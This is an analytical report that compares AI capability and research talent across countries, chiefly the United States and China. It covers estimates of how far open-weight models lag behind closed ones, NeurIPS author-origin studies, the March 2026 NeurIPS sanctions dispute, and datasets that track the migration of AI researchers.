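| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 months |

The practical effect of a lag depends on how fast the leading models improve. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so over a 4.4-month lag it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about seven hours.

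### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from differences in the tasks tested. Chinese models do better on general indices than on cyberattacks, so Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag and Barry's of six to seven months can both be right. The two estimates also concern different models, and Barry's predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Whether the lag is measured for Chinese models or for open-weight models matters more for earlier years. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models between January 2023 and October 2025 was three months, less than half its average for Chinese models over nearly the same period. One reason is that some of the best open-weight models were then American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's calculation. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight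 models, and the best American one in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The open-weight lag is now a reasonable estimate of China's, but it can be slightly too long because China also has closed models. In March 2026, the closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was ten Arena points ahead of the best open-weight model.

Researchers also disagree about when a model has caught up. For its 2026 average, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six.

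A single model's lag also depends on the dates used. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and planned to release its weights on 4 November. Kimi was 52 days behind on the first date, 64 on the second and 93 by Raschka's count in December. For comparing countries, the first date best shows when China reached that level, because people could already use the model through Moonshot's service. The December figure better describes how far behind China was in December.

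Together, the estimates show that the gap clearly narrowed between early 2024 and early 2025, with no clear trend after that. For 2026, a general lag of three to six months is most plausible.

### France, South Korea, Canada and the UAE

France comes closest to the two leaders. Its best developer, Mistral AI, had a rating of 1,416 on Arena in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Mistral was 87 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that Claude would win 62 per cent of comparisons between them. It was 48 points behind the best Chinese model and 81 points ahead of Meta, which spends far more on computing. Mistral's rating was higher than that of the American leader in February 2025, so on this measure France was at most 13 months behind.

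Mistral has since released a larger open-weight model, Mistral Large 4. Digital Matters' *Mistral Large 4 vs Kimi K3 vs Qwen3.8* (2026) compares it with two Chinese models. Raschka found no open-weight model above Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if he included Mistral Large 4, it was at least three months behind the American frontier in December 2026.

There is much less evidence for South Korea, Canada and the UAE. Stanford HAI's Arena chart shows only five American developers, two Chinese and one French. LG AI Research in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE have published open-weight models, so the same minimum of three months applies to any of them that Raschka considered. The true gap is probably much larger. The UAE's Falcon-40B, released in May 2023, scored 102 on the ECI when GPT-4 already scored 126. South Korea's third place in the count of notable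 models for 2025 therefore doesn't imply that it is third in capability.

Whether the United Kingdom is at the frontier depends on which country Google DeepMind's models are counted under. When Epoch AI listed them under both the United Kingdom and the United States, the two countries shared the highest score in the comparison with China, 154 for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's table from May 2026 lists the same models under the United States alone. If Poleg used the newer label to calculate compute shares, that would be another reason why the rest of the world's share has fallen almost to zero.

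### Whether the true gap is larger

Critics of the short lag estimates argue that Chinese developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports them. It finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Mantell and Stewart report a similar pattern from a test on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, in which open-weight models struggled even when the tasks were well defined.

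American companies also optimise for rankings. Stanford HAI reports that Meta was accused of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed. SPAR (2026), a research dashboard covering 447 models, finds that developers' own benchmark scores are on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese companies exaggerate their results more, but it can't show whether they train more for public benchmarks, because a model trained that way will also do well when an independent tester runs the benchmark. The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks is better evidence, and it suggests that the general indices understate China's lag.

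Another objection is that Chinese models learn from American ones through distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a rival's answers. This would help explain how Chinese companies keep up with so little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation accounts for much of the Chinese companies' progress, a short lag partly reflects access to American models and could grow if American companies cut that access off.

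How Chinese models gained their abilities doesn't change what they can do today, but it matters for forecasts and for judging whether China could lead by itself. Interconnects credits Kimi K3 to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and architecture, but it relies on the company's release materials, where Moonshot is unlikely to disclose any copying.

Unreleased models are the hardest problem, because outsiders can't test them. Both Raschka and Epoch AI caution that American laboratories may have reached a given level well before they released a model. The same can be true of Chinese laboratories, so what matters is the difference:

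true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If American companies hold back their models for four months and Chinese companies for one, a public lag of three months means a true lag of six. If both hold back their models for the same time, the true lag is still three months. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding back a leading model. A company that is trying to catch up has less reason to wait, so the American delay is probably longer, and the public figures are more likely to understate the gap than to overstate it.

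## Where the authors of leading conference papers work: the NeurIPS studies of 2019, 2022 and 2025

Counts and tests of models measure what developers have already built. The main data series on researchers covers those with papers at the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2019, 59 per cent of these researchers worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China. By 2025, more worked in China than in the United States.

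### From a list of papers to national shares

MacroPolo started the series in 2020 with its Global AI Talent Tracker. It chose NeurIPS because many people in the industry consider it the top research conference, and because it rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives. The method has four steps:

1. Take the papers that NeurIPS accepted in a given year and draw a random sample.
2. For each author in the sample, find the first degree, the graduate school and the current employer.
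3. Treat the country of the first degree as the author's country of origin and the country of the employer as the workplace. Students count as working at their university.
4. Divide the number of authors in each country by the size of the sample.

One of the 675 researchers in the 2019 sample was Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) reports that Yang earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The 2019 data therefore list China as his country of origin and the United States as his place of work. He returned to China to start Moonshot in 2023, so a new edition would list China as his place of work.

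Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2019 study, calls the first degree a rough proxy for country of origin. It misclassifies people who go abroad as undergraduates. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from an American university counts as American, so the Chinese share of origins is probably slightly too low.

MacroPolo repeated the study for the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and closed in 2025. Two organisations have since continued the series separately. For The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), journalists randomly selected 600 papers from the 2025 conference and traced almost 4,000 authors, using AI and manual searches. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from Carnegie Endowment's China centre (September 2026), covers more than 10,000 authors from the same conference. Carnegie took the career histories from OpenReview, the platform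 through which researchers submit their papers (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026). Researchers enter these histories themselves, and Carnegie processed them with AI coding tools and human checks.

### How the shares changed

| | MacroPolo, 2019 | MacroPolo, 2022 | The Economist, 2025 | Carnegie, 2022 | Carnegie, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
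| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Two-country share | 70% | 70% | 69% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | 12% | – | 13% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 58% | 68% | 57% | 69% |

The decimals in Carnegie's workplace shares come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The 58 per cent in the last row is The Economist's figure, because MacroPolo reported only that more Chinese researchers were staying.

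America's share of authors fell by almost half between 2019 and 2025, but the number of authors working in America grew. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. Multiplying each country's share by these totals gives a rough estimate of its output. America's rose from about 840 papers to about 1,860, and China's from about 160 to about 2,150.

China's workplace share grew for two reasons. More of the authors started out in China, and more of those who did so stayed or came back. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all authors who both studied and work in China:

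2019: 0.29 × 0.37 = 0.11
2025: 0.51 × 0.68 = 0.35

The 2025 result would have been 0.19 if only the share of Chinese origin had grown, and 0.20 if only the share working in China had grown. The two changes therefore contributed about equally, and each increased the other's effect.

The calculation also shows that few foreigners work in Chinese AI research. Authors with a Chinese first degree account for about 35 of the 37 percentage points in China's share by workplace. American institutions depend much more on people from elsewhere. About 35 per cent of their authors in 2025 had a Chinese first degree, the same share as had an American one.

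More Chinese researchers are also returning from abroad. The Economist found that 12 per cent of the Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone back by 2019, and 28 per cent by 2025. But Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of the 100 Chinese-educated authors who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there six years later. The American share therefore fell mainly because so many new authors work in China, rather than because established ones left.

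The rest of the world's share of authors barely changed, from 30 per cent in 2019 to 31 per cent in The Economist's sample for 2025. The Economist also counted first authors by country for nearly all papers at the 2025 conference, which gives a better view of the smaller countries.

| Country | First authors, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | 37.3% |
| United States | 1,810 | 31.4% |
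| South Korea | 244 | 4.2% |
| United Kingdom | 230 | 4.0% |
| Germany | 210 | 3.6% |
| Singapore | 157 | 2.7% |
| Canada | 140 | 2.4% |
| Switzerland | 129 | 2.2% |
| France | 103 | 1.8% |
| 38 other countries and a few unknown | 588 | 10.2% |

South Korea is third here, as in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025. France is ninth, although its best developer, Mistral, comes closest to the best American and Chinese developers on Arena. Mistral needs a few strong teams and enough money, but it doesn't need a large share of the world's conference papers.

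The counts cover every country, so the HHI can be calculated in full. It is 0.25, the same as for about 4.1 countries with equal shares. For 2019, the American and Chinese shares alone contribute 0.36, so the full HHI was at least 0.36 and the effective number of countries was at most 2.8. Researchers became less concentrated in a single country over this period, but the combined American and Chinese share hardly changed.

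Nearly all of this change happened before 2022. The American and Chinese shares alone give an HHI of at least 0.25 in MacroPolo's 2022 edition, and at least 0.29 for 2022 and 0.28 for 2025 in Carnegie's figures. China has overtaken the United States since 2022, but this has little effect on the HHI because the index depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which country holds them.

### How comparable the editions are

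The samples differ greatly in size. With 675 researchers, the American share in 2019 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the fall from 59 to 32 per cent.

China leads by only five points in The Economist's sample of almost 4,000 authors. These authors come from 600 papers, and co-authors often work at the same institution, so the sample is less reliable than one of the same size made up of unrelated authors. If each author's country were independent of their co-authors' countries, the margin of error for the lead would be under three points. If each paper's authors all worked in the same country, it would be about seven points, and the lead could be due to chance. The count of first authors, which puts China six points ahead, has almost no sampling error because it includes nearly every paper.

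Weighting can also change the result. If a Chinese paper has ten authors and an American paper has two, China has 83 per cent of the authors but half of the papers. A count of authors would therefore exaggerate China's share if Chinese teams were larger than American ones. This doesn't seem to have happened in 2025, because the shares of first authors (37 and 31 per cent) nearly match those of all authors (37 and 32 per cent). There is no such check for 2019 and 2022.

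A sample of papers also gives more weight to people who publish a lot. The Economist's 600 papers average between six and seven authors. At that rate, all 5,823 papers would list about 38,000 names, but Carnegie counts 25,677 authors, so the average author must appear on about one and a half papers. Someone with three papers is about three times as likely to enter the sample as someone with one.

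Carnegie's sample has a different weakness. It includes only the 40 per cent of authors whose full careers Carnegie could trace. If researchers in China fill in their OpenReview profiles more thoroughly than others, for example, they will be overrepresented. Carnegie finds that 57 per cent of authors have a first degree from China, while The Economist finds 51 per cent. This difference is too large to be due to chance alone, and such a bias might explain it.

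The figures for 2022 don't match either. MacroPolo put 42 per cent of authors in the United States and 28 per cent in China, while Carnegie gives 46.4 and 27.1 per cent for the same conference. Leaving out authors with an unknown employer would have raised both shares, but China's fell. Carnegie must therefore have assigned some authors to different countries or weighted them differently, although it describes its method as the same. The safest way to measure the change since 2022 is to use Carnegie's figures for both years. These show that China gained 13.5 percentage points and the United States lost 12.2. Comparing MacroPolo's figures with The Economist's instead gives a gain of nine points for China and a loss of ten for the United States.

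Part of the discrepancy could come from the attribution rule. The Economist's workplace shares refer to "Chinese organisations" and American ones, which suggests that it classified workplaces by the employer's headquarters, as MacroPolo's first study did. The Economist's first-author count, however, refers to where people are based.

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, and it uses this label for its workplace shares in both 2019 and 2022. The two editions thus cover the same tier, at least in name. The label seems to come from the acceptance rate, which was 21.6 per cent in 2019 and 25.6 per cent in 2022. For 2025, KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports 21,575 submissions and 5,290 accepted papers, or 24.5 per cent. (Carnegie's higher total of 5,823 probably includes papers from the conference's smaller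 tracks.)

An acceptance rate is a poor measure of a researcher's rank. Many good researchers don't submit anything to NeurIPS, and an author who has one paper accepted out of four counts as much as one whose papers are always accepted. The rate also stayed stable while the number of accepted papers quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. The number of researchers of the same quality probably didn't quadruple, so the later conferences probably include more lower-ranked researchers, which favours whichever country has trained the most new ones.

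### Whether these authors are the top researchers

NeurIPS may not represent the field, according to The Economist. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotions, and China's culture of open-source models may encourage them to publish. America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. Both factors would make NeurIPS papers overstate China's strength in the field.

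A fairly small number of researchers whose work never appears at NeurIPS could reverse the ranking. China's lead in Carnegie's data is 6.4 percentage points, or about 1,600 people when applied to all 25,677 authors. The two countries would be level if American laboratories employed 1,600 more unpublished researchers of this calibre than Chinese laboratories did. That is plausible for an industry that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though nobody outside these companies knows the number. Chinese companies also have researchers who don't publish, so the American total would need to be higher than 1,600.

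Some evidence suggests that the staff of frontier laboratories differ from NeurIPS authors. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 people whom OpenAI credits for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent have a Chinese first degree. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's list includes designers, managers and marketing staff. A leaked list from Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, which covers only researchers, described half of them as being from China. At DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a foreign degree.

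A laboratory's secrecy can affect the figures for where researchers come from as well as where they work. If OpenAI's researchers stop publishing, its Chinese-educated and American-educated staff both disappear from the sample, and the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rises even if nobody moves. This could explain part of the increase in that share from 58 to 68 per cent since 2022, because American laboratories became more secretive over the same years.

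Other data suggest that China's position weakens as the standard rises. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). That ratio is 3.6 to one, compared with 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors. Almost half of the Chinese researchers are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West.

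The United States still produces slightly more of the most influential papers than China. Stanford HAI's AI Index counts each year's 100 most-cited AI papers by country. The American number fell from 64 for 2021 to 46 for 2024, while the Chinese number rose from 33 to 41. China therefore has a large share of the most-cited papers as well as more papers overall.

The combined American and Chinese total also fell, from 97 to 87. Other countries may have gained, but a drop in collaboration between the two could also lower the total if Stanford HAI counts joint papers for both countries, as it does with models. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China.

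Like the conference data, citations leave out work that companies keep secret. They also take years to accumulate, and researchers tend to cite people they know, which helps countries with large research communities.

MacroPolo measures quality with a smaller group that it calls the top 2 per cent. Its study of the 2018 conference identified this group by the few papers that the organisers chose for oral presentations. Chinese-born researchers did about 9 per cent of that elite research and about a quarter of the work in the wider group. By 2022, their share of the wider group was 47 per cent. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) puts their share of the world's top AI experts at over a quarter, which most likely refers to the top 2 per cent. If so, their share grew quickly in both groups but was still much smaller in the top 2 per cent.

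These are figures for origin. MacroPolo called the United States "far and away the leading destination" for the top 2 per cent to work in 2022, when it had 60 per cent of the top institutions. The Economist and Carnegie report 2025 shares only for the wider group, so their figures can't show whether China has also overtaken the United States among the top 2 per cent.

The ranking of institutions also depends on the counting method. Carnegie puts Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third in 2025, whereas Google led in 2022. AI World, a European project that maps the AI industry, counts each institution once per paper. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua came first and Google second by that method. Google may rank higher on this count because its researchers are spread over more papers.

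NeurIPS covers everything from theory to medical imaging, and an author of a paper on either counts as much as the person who leads the training of a frontier model. NeurIPS authors are therefore a better measure of a country's supply of skilled researchers than of the people training frontier models there today.

### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

On 23 March 2026, the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the handbook ruled out "services", including peer review and publication, for anyone representing an organisation under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database of such organisations. The database included Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations, so their researchers could apparently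 no longer submit papers.

Chinese professional bodies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviews. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for scientists and engineers, said it would stop funding trips to the conference. Reuters reports that CAST would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying results in its funding programmes, though Chinese academic societies could still consider the papers' impact.

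NeurIPS reversed the rule four days after publishing the handbook and apologised. It said it had meant to apply only a narrower list, aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed poor communication with its lawyers. CAST still kept to its decision not to count papers from the 2026 conference when it assesses scientists' work.

The dispute supports The Economist's point about incentives. CAST could threaten to stop counting NeurIPS papers only because Chinese institutions had been counting them. The dispute may also have changed the incentive between the 2025 and 2026 conferences, in which case the two years are not comparable.

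Researchers had until May to submit papers. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided against it because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another was still undecided. The loss of travel money affects the data less, because the studies count accepted papers' authors whether or not they attend.

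No count of Chinese submissions or acceptances for 2026 appears to be public yet, but the size of the conference makes a large boycott unlikely. *AI顶会正在悄然改变* (2026), an article in China Science Daily (中国科学报), puts the number of papers at almost 8,000, over a third more than in 2025. In 2025, first authors in China wrote about 2,150 papers and those elsewhere wrote about 3,600. For China's number to have fallen in 2026, the rest of the world's would have had to grow by more than 60 per cent in a year, while the whole conference grew by about 30 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025.

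China's share is harder to predict than its number of papers because it also depends on how many papers other countries produce. Output elsewhere could grow by 30 per cent, which would give China about 41 per cent of the papers in 2026, or by 45 per cent, which would give it about 35 per cent, less than in 2025.

The China Computer Federation lowered its rating of IJCAI, an older international AI conference, before the 2026 meeting. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review of that meeting on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), found that Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers as a result, though visa problems kept many of them from attending. CAST's refusal to count NeurIPS papers at all is a harsher penalty than a lower rating, so researchers may have reacted to it more strongly.

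The 2025 conference is therefore the last one for which the series is free of this problem. If China's share falls in 2026, the dispute could explain it without any change in where researchers work, while a rise would have happened despite the dispute. The same uncertainty affects The Economist's projection that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. Extending the changes between 2022 and 2025 in a straight line gives about 46 per cent for China and 22 per cent for the United States, which matches the projection, but assumes that Chinese researchers will keep sending their best work to NeurIPS. CAST and other national bodies have been asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how they could compete with NeurIPS.

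## Who moves: datasets that follow researchers between countries

The conference studies show where researchers worked in a given year. When a country's share falls between two conferences, the cause could be that people left, that fewer arrived or that other countries trained more. Datasets that follow individuals can help to separate these causes, because the number of researchers in a country changes like this:

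next year's stock = this year's stock + people entering the field − people leaving the field + arrivals from abroad − departures

A country's net flow is arrivals minus departures. Researchers measure movement in three main ways. They trace a fixed group again some years later, match papers and code to their authors' careers, or count location changes on online profiles.

### A hundred researchers, six years later

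Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities and three were in other countries.

Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the company employees were at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. One advantage of a fixed group over repeated conference samples is that it still includes people who have stopped publishing.

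The ten who went to China include five professors, two leaders at large technology companies and two start-up founders, one of whom is Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. A headcount gives Yang the same weight as any doctoral student, so it is a poor measure of how much China gained from these ten.

Because the group is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who stayed is wide, from about 79 to 92 per cent. If departures were spread evenly over six years, the central estimate is that 2.3 per cent of the group left American institutions each year, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.9 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang note that around 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate used to stay for the long term. Their result is consistent with no change from that rate, but also with a doubling of the share who leave.

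The attribution rule adds some doubt. If the follow-up kept MacroPolo's headquarters rule, a few of the 87 may live in China.

Tracking a fixed group of researchers measures retention but not new arrivals. If Chinese graduates had all stopped moving to the United States in 2020, the result would still have been 87. Sheehan and Zhuang therefore warn that the United States may be keeping its Chinese researchers while attracting fewer new ones.

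The conference figures suggest that newcomers kept coming. Authors with a Chinese first degree and an American workplace fell from about 15 per cent of all authors in 2019 to about 11 per cent in 2025, but the conference grew fourfold, so their number must have roughly tripled. Most of the 2025 group can't have been in the 2019 group. Some were probably already in the United States in 2019 as students who had not yet published, so the figures are only indirect evidence of new arrivals.

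### What fell by 89 per cent

Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 gives much worse figures for the United States. One of its headline findings is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. Lynch repeats both figures in her summary, but refers to AI "scholars".

The data come from Zeki Data, a British company. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's report, Zeki identifies people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. It then collects their career histories from public sources and assigns each person to a country for each year, based on where they worked. A change of country counts as a departure from one and an arrival in the other.

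The headline's percentages for people moving to the United States almost certainly refer to net flow rather than arrivals, because the chapter it comes from measures mobility only as net flow. Stanford HAI gives a net flow of 324.6 at the peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025, as twelve-month rolling averages, but doesn't state the unit. Every value in the chart is a whole number of twelfths, which is what averaging twelve monthly counts of people would produce. If the values are such averages, multiplying by 12 gives the net gain per year. The two percentages in the headline also imply approximate values for 2017 and 2024.

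| Year | Net flow per month | Net flow per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 236 | about 2,800 | Implied by the 89 per cent fall |
| 2022 | 324.6 | 3,895 | Stated |
| 2024 | about 130 | about 1,560 | Implied by the 80 per cent fall |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 | Stated |

If these implied values are right, the net flow was higher in 2022 than in 2017, so the whole decline "since 2017" happened after 2022 and amounts to 92 per cent of the 2022 peak.

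A net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only moderately. In an invented example, 500 people arrive each month and 370 leave, for a net gain of 130. If arrivals fall by 24 per cent to 380 and departures by 4 per cent to 354, the net gain drops by 80 per cent to 26. It would be wrong to report this as an 80 per cent fall in the number of people moving to the country. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that cross-border moves by AI professionals fell by 12 per cent worldwide in 2025. That figure covers all countries and a different group of people, but it suggests that the number of people moving has changed much less than the net flow into the United States.

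Migration adds to the number of researchers in a country as long as the net flow is positive, even if that flow is falling. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, so a net gain of 312 added about 0.1 per cent. Even the record gain of 2022 equals less than 2 per cent of the 2025 stock. Most growth must come from people who enter the field within the country, including foreign students who arrived before they qualified for Zeki's count.

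In 2025, the United States still had the largest net gain of the 21 countries in the chart. The United Kingdom was second with 62 people. India had the largest net loss, 203 people, followed by Canada with 85.

Much of the American decline seems to involve India. Stanford HAI describes the two countries' flows as near mirror images, because the United States has been the main destination for Indian AI talent. If fewer people leave India, the net American gain and the net Indian loss both shrink. The headline is therefore weak evidence about competition between the United States and China, although readers could easily interpret it as being about that.

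### How reliable the latest year is

People often update their online profiles late, especially after a layoff or a career break. When a profile has no recent entry, Zeki assumes the person still lives in the last known country. This prevents people from dropping out of the stock, but Zeki may count some of them in a country they have left.

Late profile updates also affect the flows. A move in late 2025 that appears on a profile in mid-2026 is missing from both the arrivals and the departures for 2025, which pushes the net flow towards zero. Zeki's rolling average smooths out noise but can't restore unrecorded moves. Stanford HAI reports that arrivals and departures have both declined recently and concludes that talent is increasingly staying within national or regional systems. Late updates would produce the same pattern. They could explain part of the fall since 2022, but explaining all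 of it would require 92 per cent of all moves to be missing, which is implausible.

Some evidence suggests that this has happened before. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* covers Zeki's own annual report from April 2025, which found that the United States had reached the "break even" point, with as many top people leaving as arriving. The report's latest full year was 2024, yet the later AI Index implies a net gain of about 1,560 people for that year. The two reports cover different sets of countries, which may explain the difference. If it doesn't, late updates have turned a year of no gain into one of moderate gain, and the 312 for 2025 could rise in the same way.

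Zeki Data also defines "top" talent broadly. *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025), the press release for its April report, refers to 800,000 people, about 30 times the number of authors at NeurIPS in 2025. We can't learn much from a group this large about the few thousand people who build frontier models.

Its coverage also seems uneven. Zeki counts 48,520 people in Germany and only 5,960 in South Korea, although South Korea had more first authors at NeurIPS in 2025. Germany may have more people who apply AI in industry, but an eightfold difference more likely means that Zeki finds people's career records more easily in some countries than in others.

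### Moves recorded on online profiles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes migration figures based on LinkedIn. Its methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, explains that a member who changes location from Paris to London counts as having migrated. LinkedIn includes members who have AI jobs or list AI skills, subtracts departures from arrivals, and divides the result by the country's total membership:

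net migration rate = (arrivals − departures) / LinkedIn members in the country × 10,000

By this measure, the United States was still gaining AI talent in 2025. Stanford HAI gives a rate of 1.22 per 10,000 members in one chart and 0.92 in another with nearly the same title. Luxembourg has the highest rate, at 5.23 in the first chart and 7.76 in the second. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the differences, so small gaps between countries in these charts mean little.

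The rates also don't directly measure concentration, which depends on the absolute number of people each country gains. A country with 500,000 members and a rate of 5 per 10,000 gains 250 people. If the United States has about 200 million members, a rate of 1.22 means a gain of about 24,400. A small country at the top of the ranking may therefore have almost no effect on concentration.

Both datasets show a net gain for the United States, but a gain of 24,400 would be nearly 80 times Zeki's figure for the same year. The datasets cover different people. LinkedIn's AI talent includes data scientists and machine learning engineers who have never published anything, while Zeki counts only people who have contributed to research, data or models.

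Comparisons over time are also risky. LinkedIn broadened its definition of AI talent in 2019 to include people with AI job titles. In 2023 it separated engineering skills from "AI literacy" skills, such as using ChatGPT, and has since counted only the engineering skills in its migration figures. A series that starts in 2022 therefore spans the 2023 change in definition.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, uses similar profiles to study where people trained. It draws on 616 million profiles from the company Revelio Labs. A language model picked out about 1.6 million AI professionals and sorted them by how technical their work is. Its output matched human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles.

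Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of the American AI workforce with a Chinese degree fell from 10.6 to 7.7 per cent. Interface links this to a growing number of people returning to China. If the American workforce had stayed the same size, 27 per cent of its Chinese-trained members would have left in 17 months. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group, 13 per cent left in six years. The share could also have fallen without anyone leaving, but only if the rest of the workforce had grown by over 40 per cent.

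The Chinese-trained share also fell in France, from 6.2 to 4.5 per cent, and in Singapore, from 15.3 to 10.8 per cent. In all three countries, the share fell by 27 to 29 per cent relative to its starting level. Migration would rarely affect such different countries so equally. A strong pull from China might explain this, but a change in how Revelio Labs collects profiles or recognises Chinese universities is at least as likely. These figures are therefore weak evidence of a mass return.

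### What happens when China is left out

Zeki, LinkedIn's migration charts and Interface all leave out people working in China. Interface attributes the gap to the low use of professional networking sites there and acknowledges it as a limitation. It still calls the United States and India a "duopoly" in AI talent by volume, which is true only among the countries it covers.

The AI Index's national figures from Zeki leave out China. They add up to about 523,000 people in 21 countries, with 42 per cent in the United States. To show how much the omission matters, the table adds China, assuming first that it has as many researchers as the United States and then that it has 3.6 times as many, the ratio in Digital Science's counts.

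| Treatment of China | US share | Chinese share | Two-country share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 42% | – | – | 0.21 |
| Same number as the United States | 30% | 30% | 59% | 0.19 |
| 3.6 times as many as the United States | 17% | 61% | 77% | 0.40 |

The HHI can therefore be slightly lower than in the data without China or almost twice as high. Zeki's data is not enough to determine the American share of the world's AI talent or how concentrated that talent is across countries. Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country has the same limitation. Stanford HAI charts the national totals only for 2025, so the totals can't show a change since 2022 even for the 21 countries.

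The flows have a similar gap. If the data counted only moves among the 21 countries, every departure would also be an arrival, and the net flows would add up to zero. For 2025, they add up to a gain of four people, so either Zeki's data include few moves to and from the rest of the world, or those moves happened to nearly cancel out. A large return of researchers to China should appear as a clear net loss for the 21 countries, unless arrivals from elsewhere offset it. But the chart can't rule out such a return, because the data may still list someone who moved to China as a resident of the United States.

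A researcher's destination matters for measuring concentration. A move from the United States to China lowers the American share but leaves the combined US-Chinese share unchanged, while a move from the United States to Germany lowers both. Tracking the combined share requires data on flows between each of the two countries and the rest of the world, and none of the profile datasets covers flows between China and the rest of the world.

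### Datasets that include China

Publication databases cover China much better than professional networking sites do. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) presents a Digital Science study based on Dimensions, the company's own publication database. The study found 30,000 AI researchers in China, far more than in any other country, according to *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (Times Higher Education, 2025).

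Digital Science's later count of 51,000 is 70 per cent higher, which is hard to explain by training or migration alone. The total probably depends a lot on how recently someone must have published to count as active, because many of the students counted may publish once and leave the field. Digital Science's American figure of 14,000 is a sixteenth of Zeki's. Such counts can give a rough ratio between countries within one edition, but the difference between two editions isn't a net flow.

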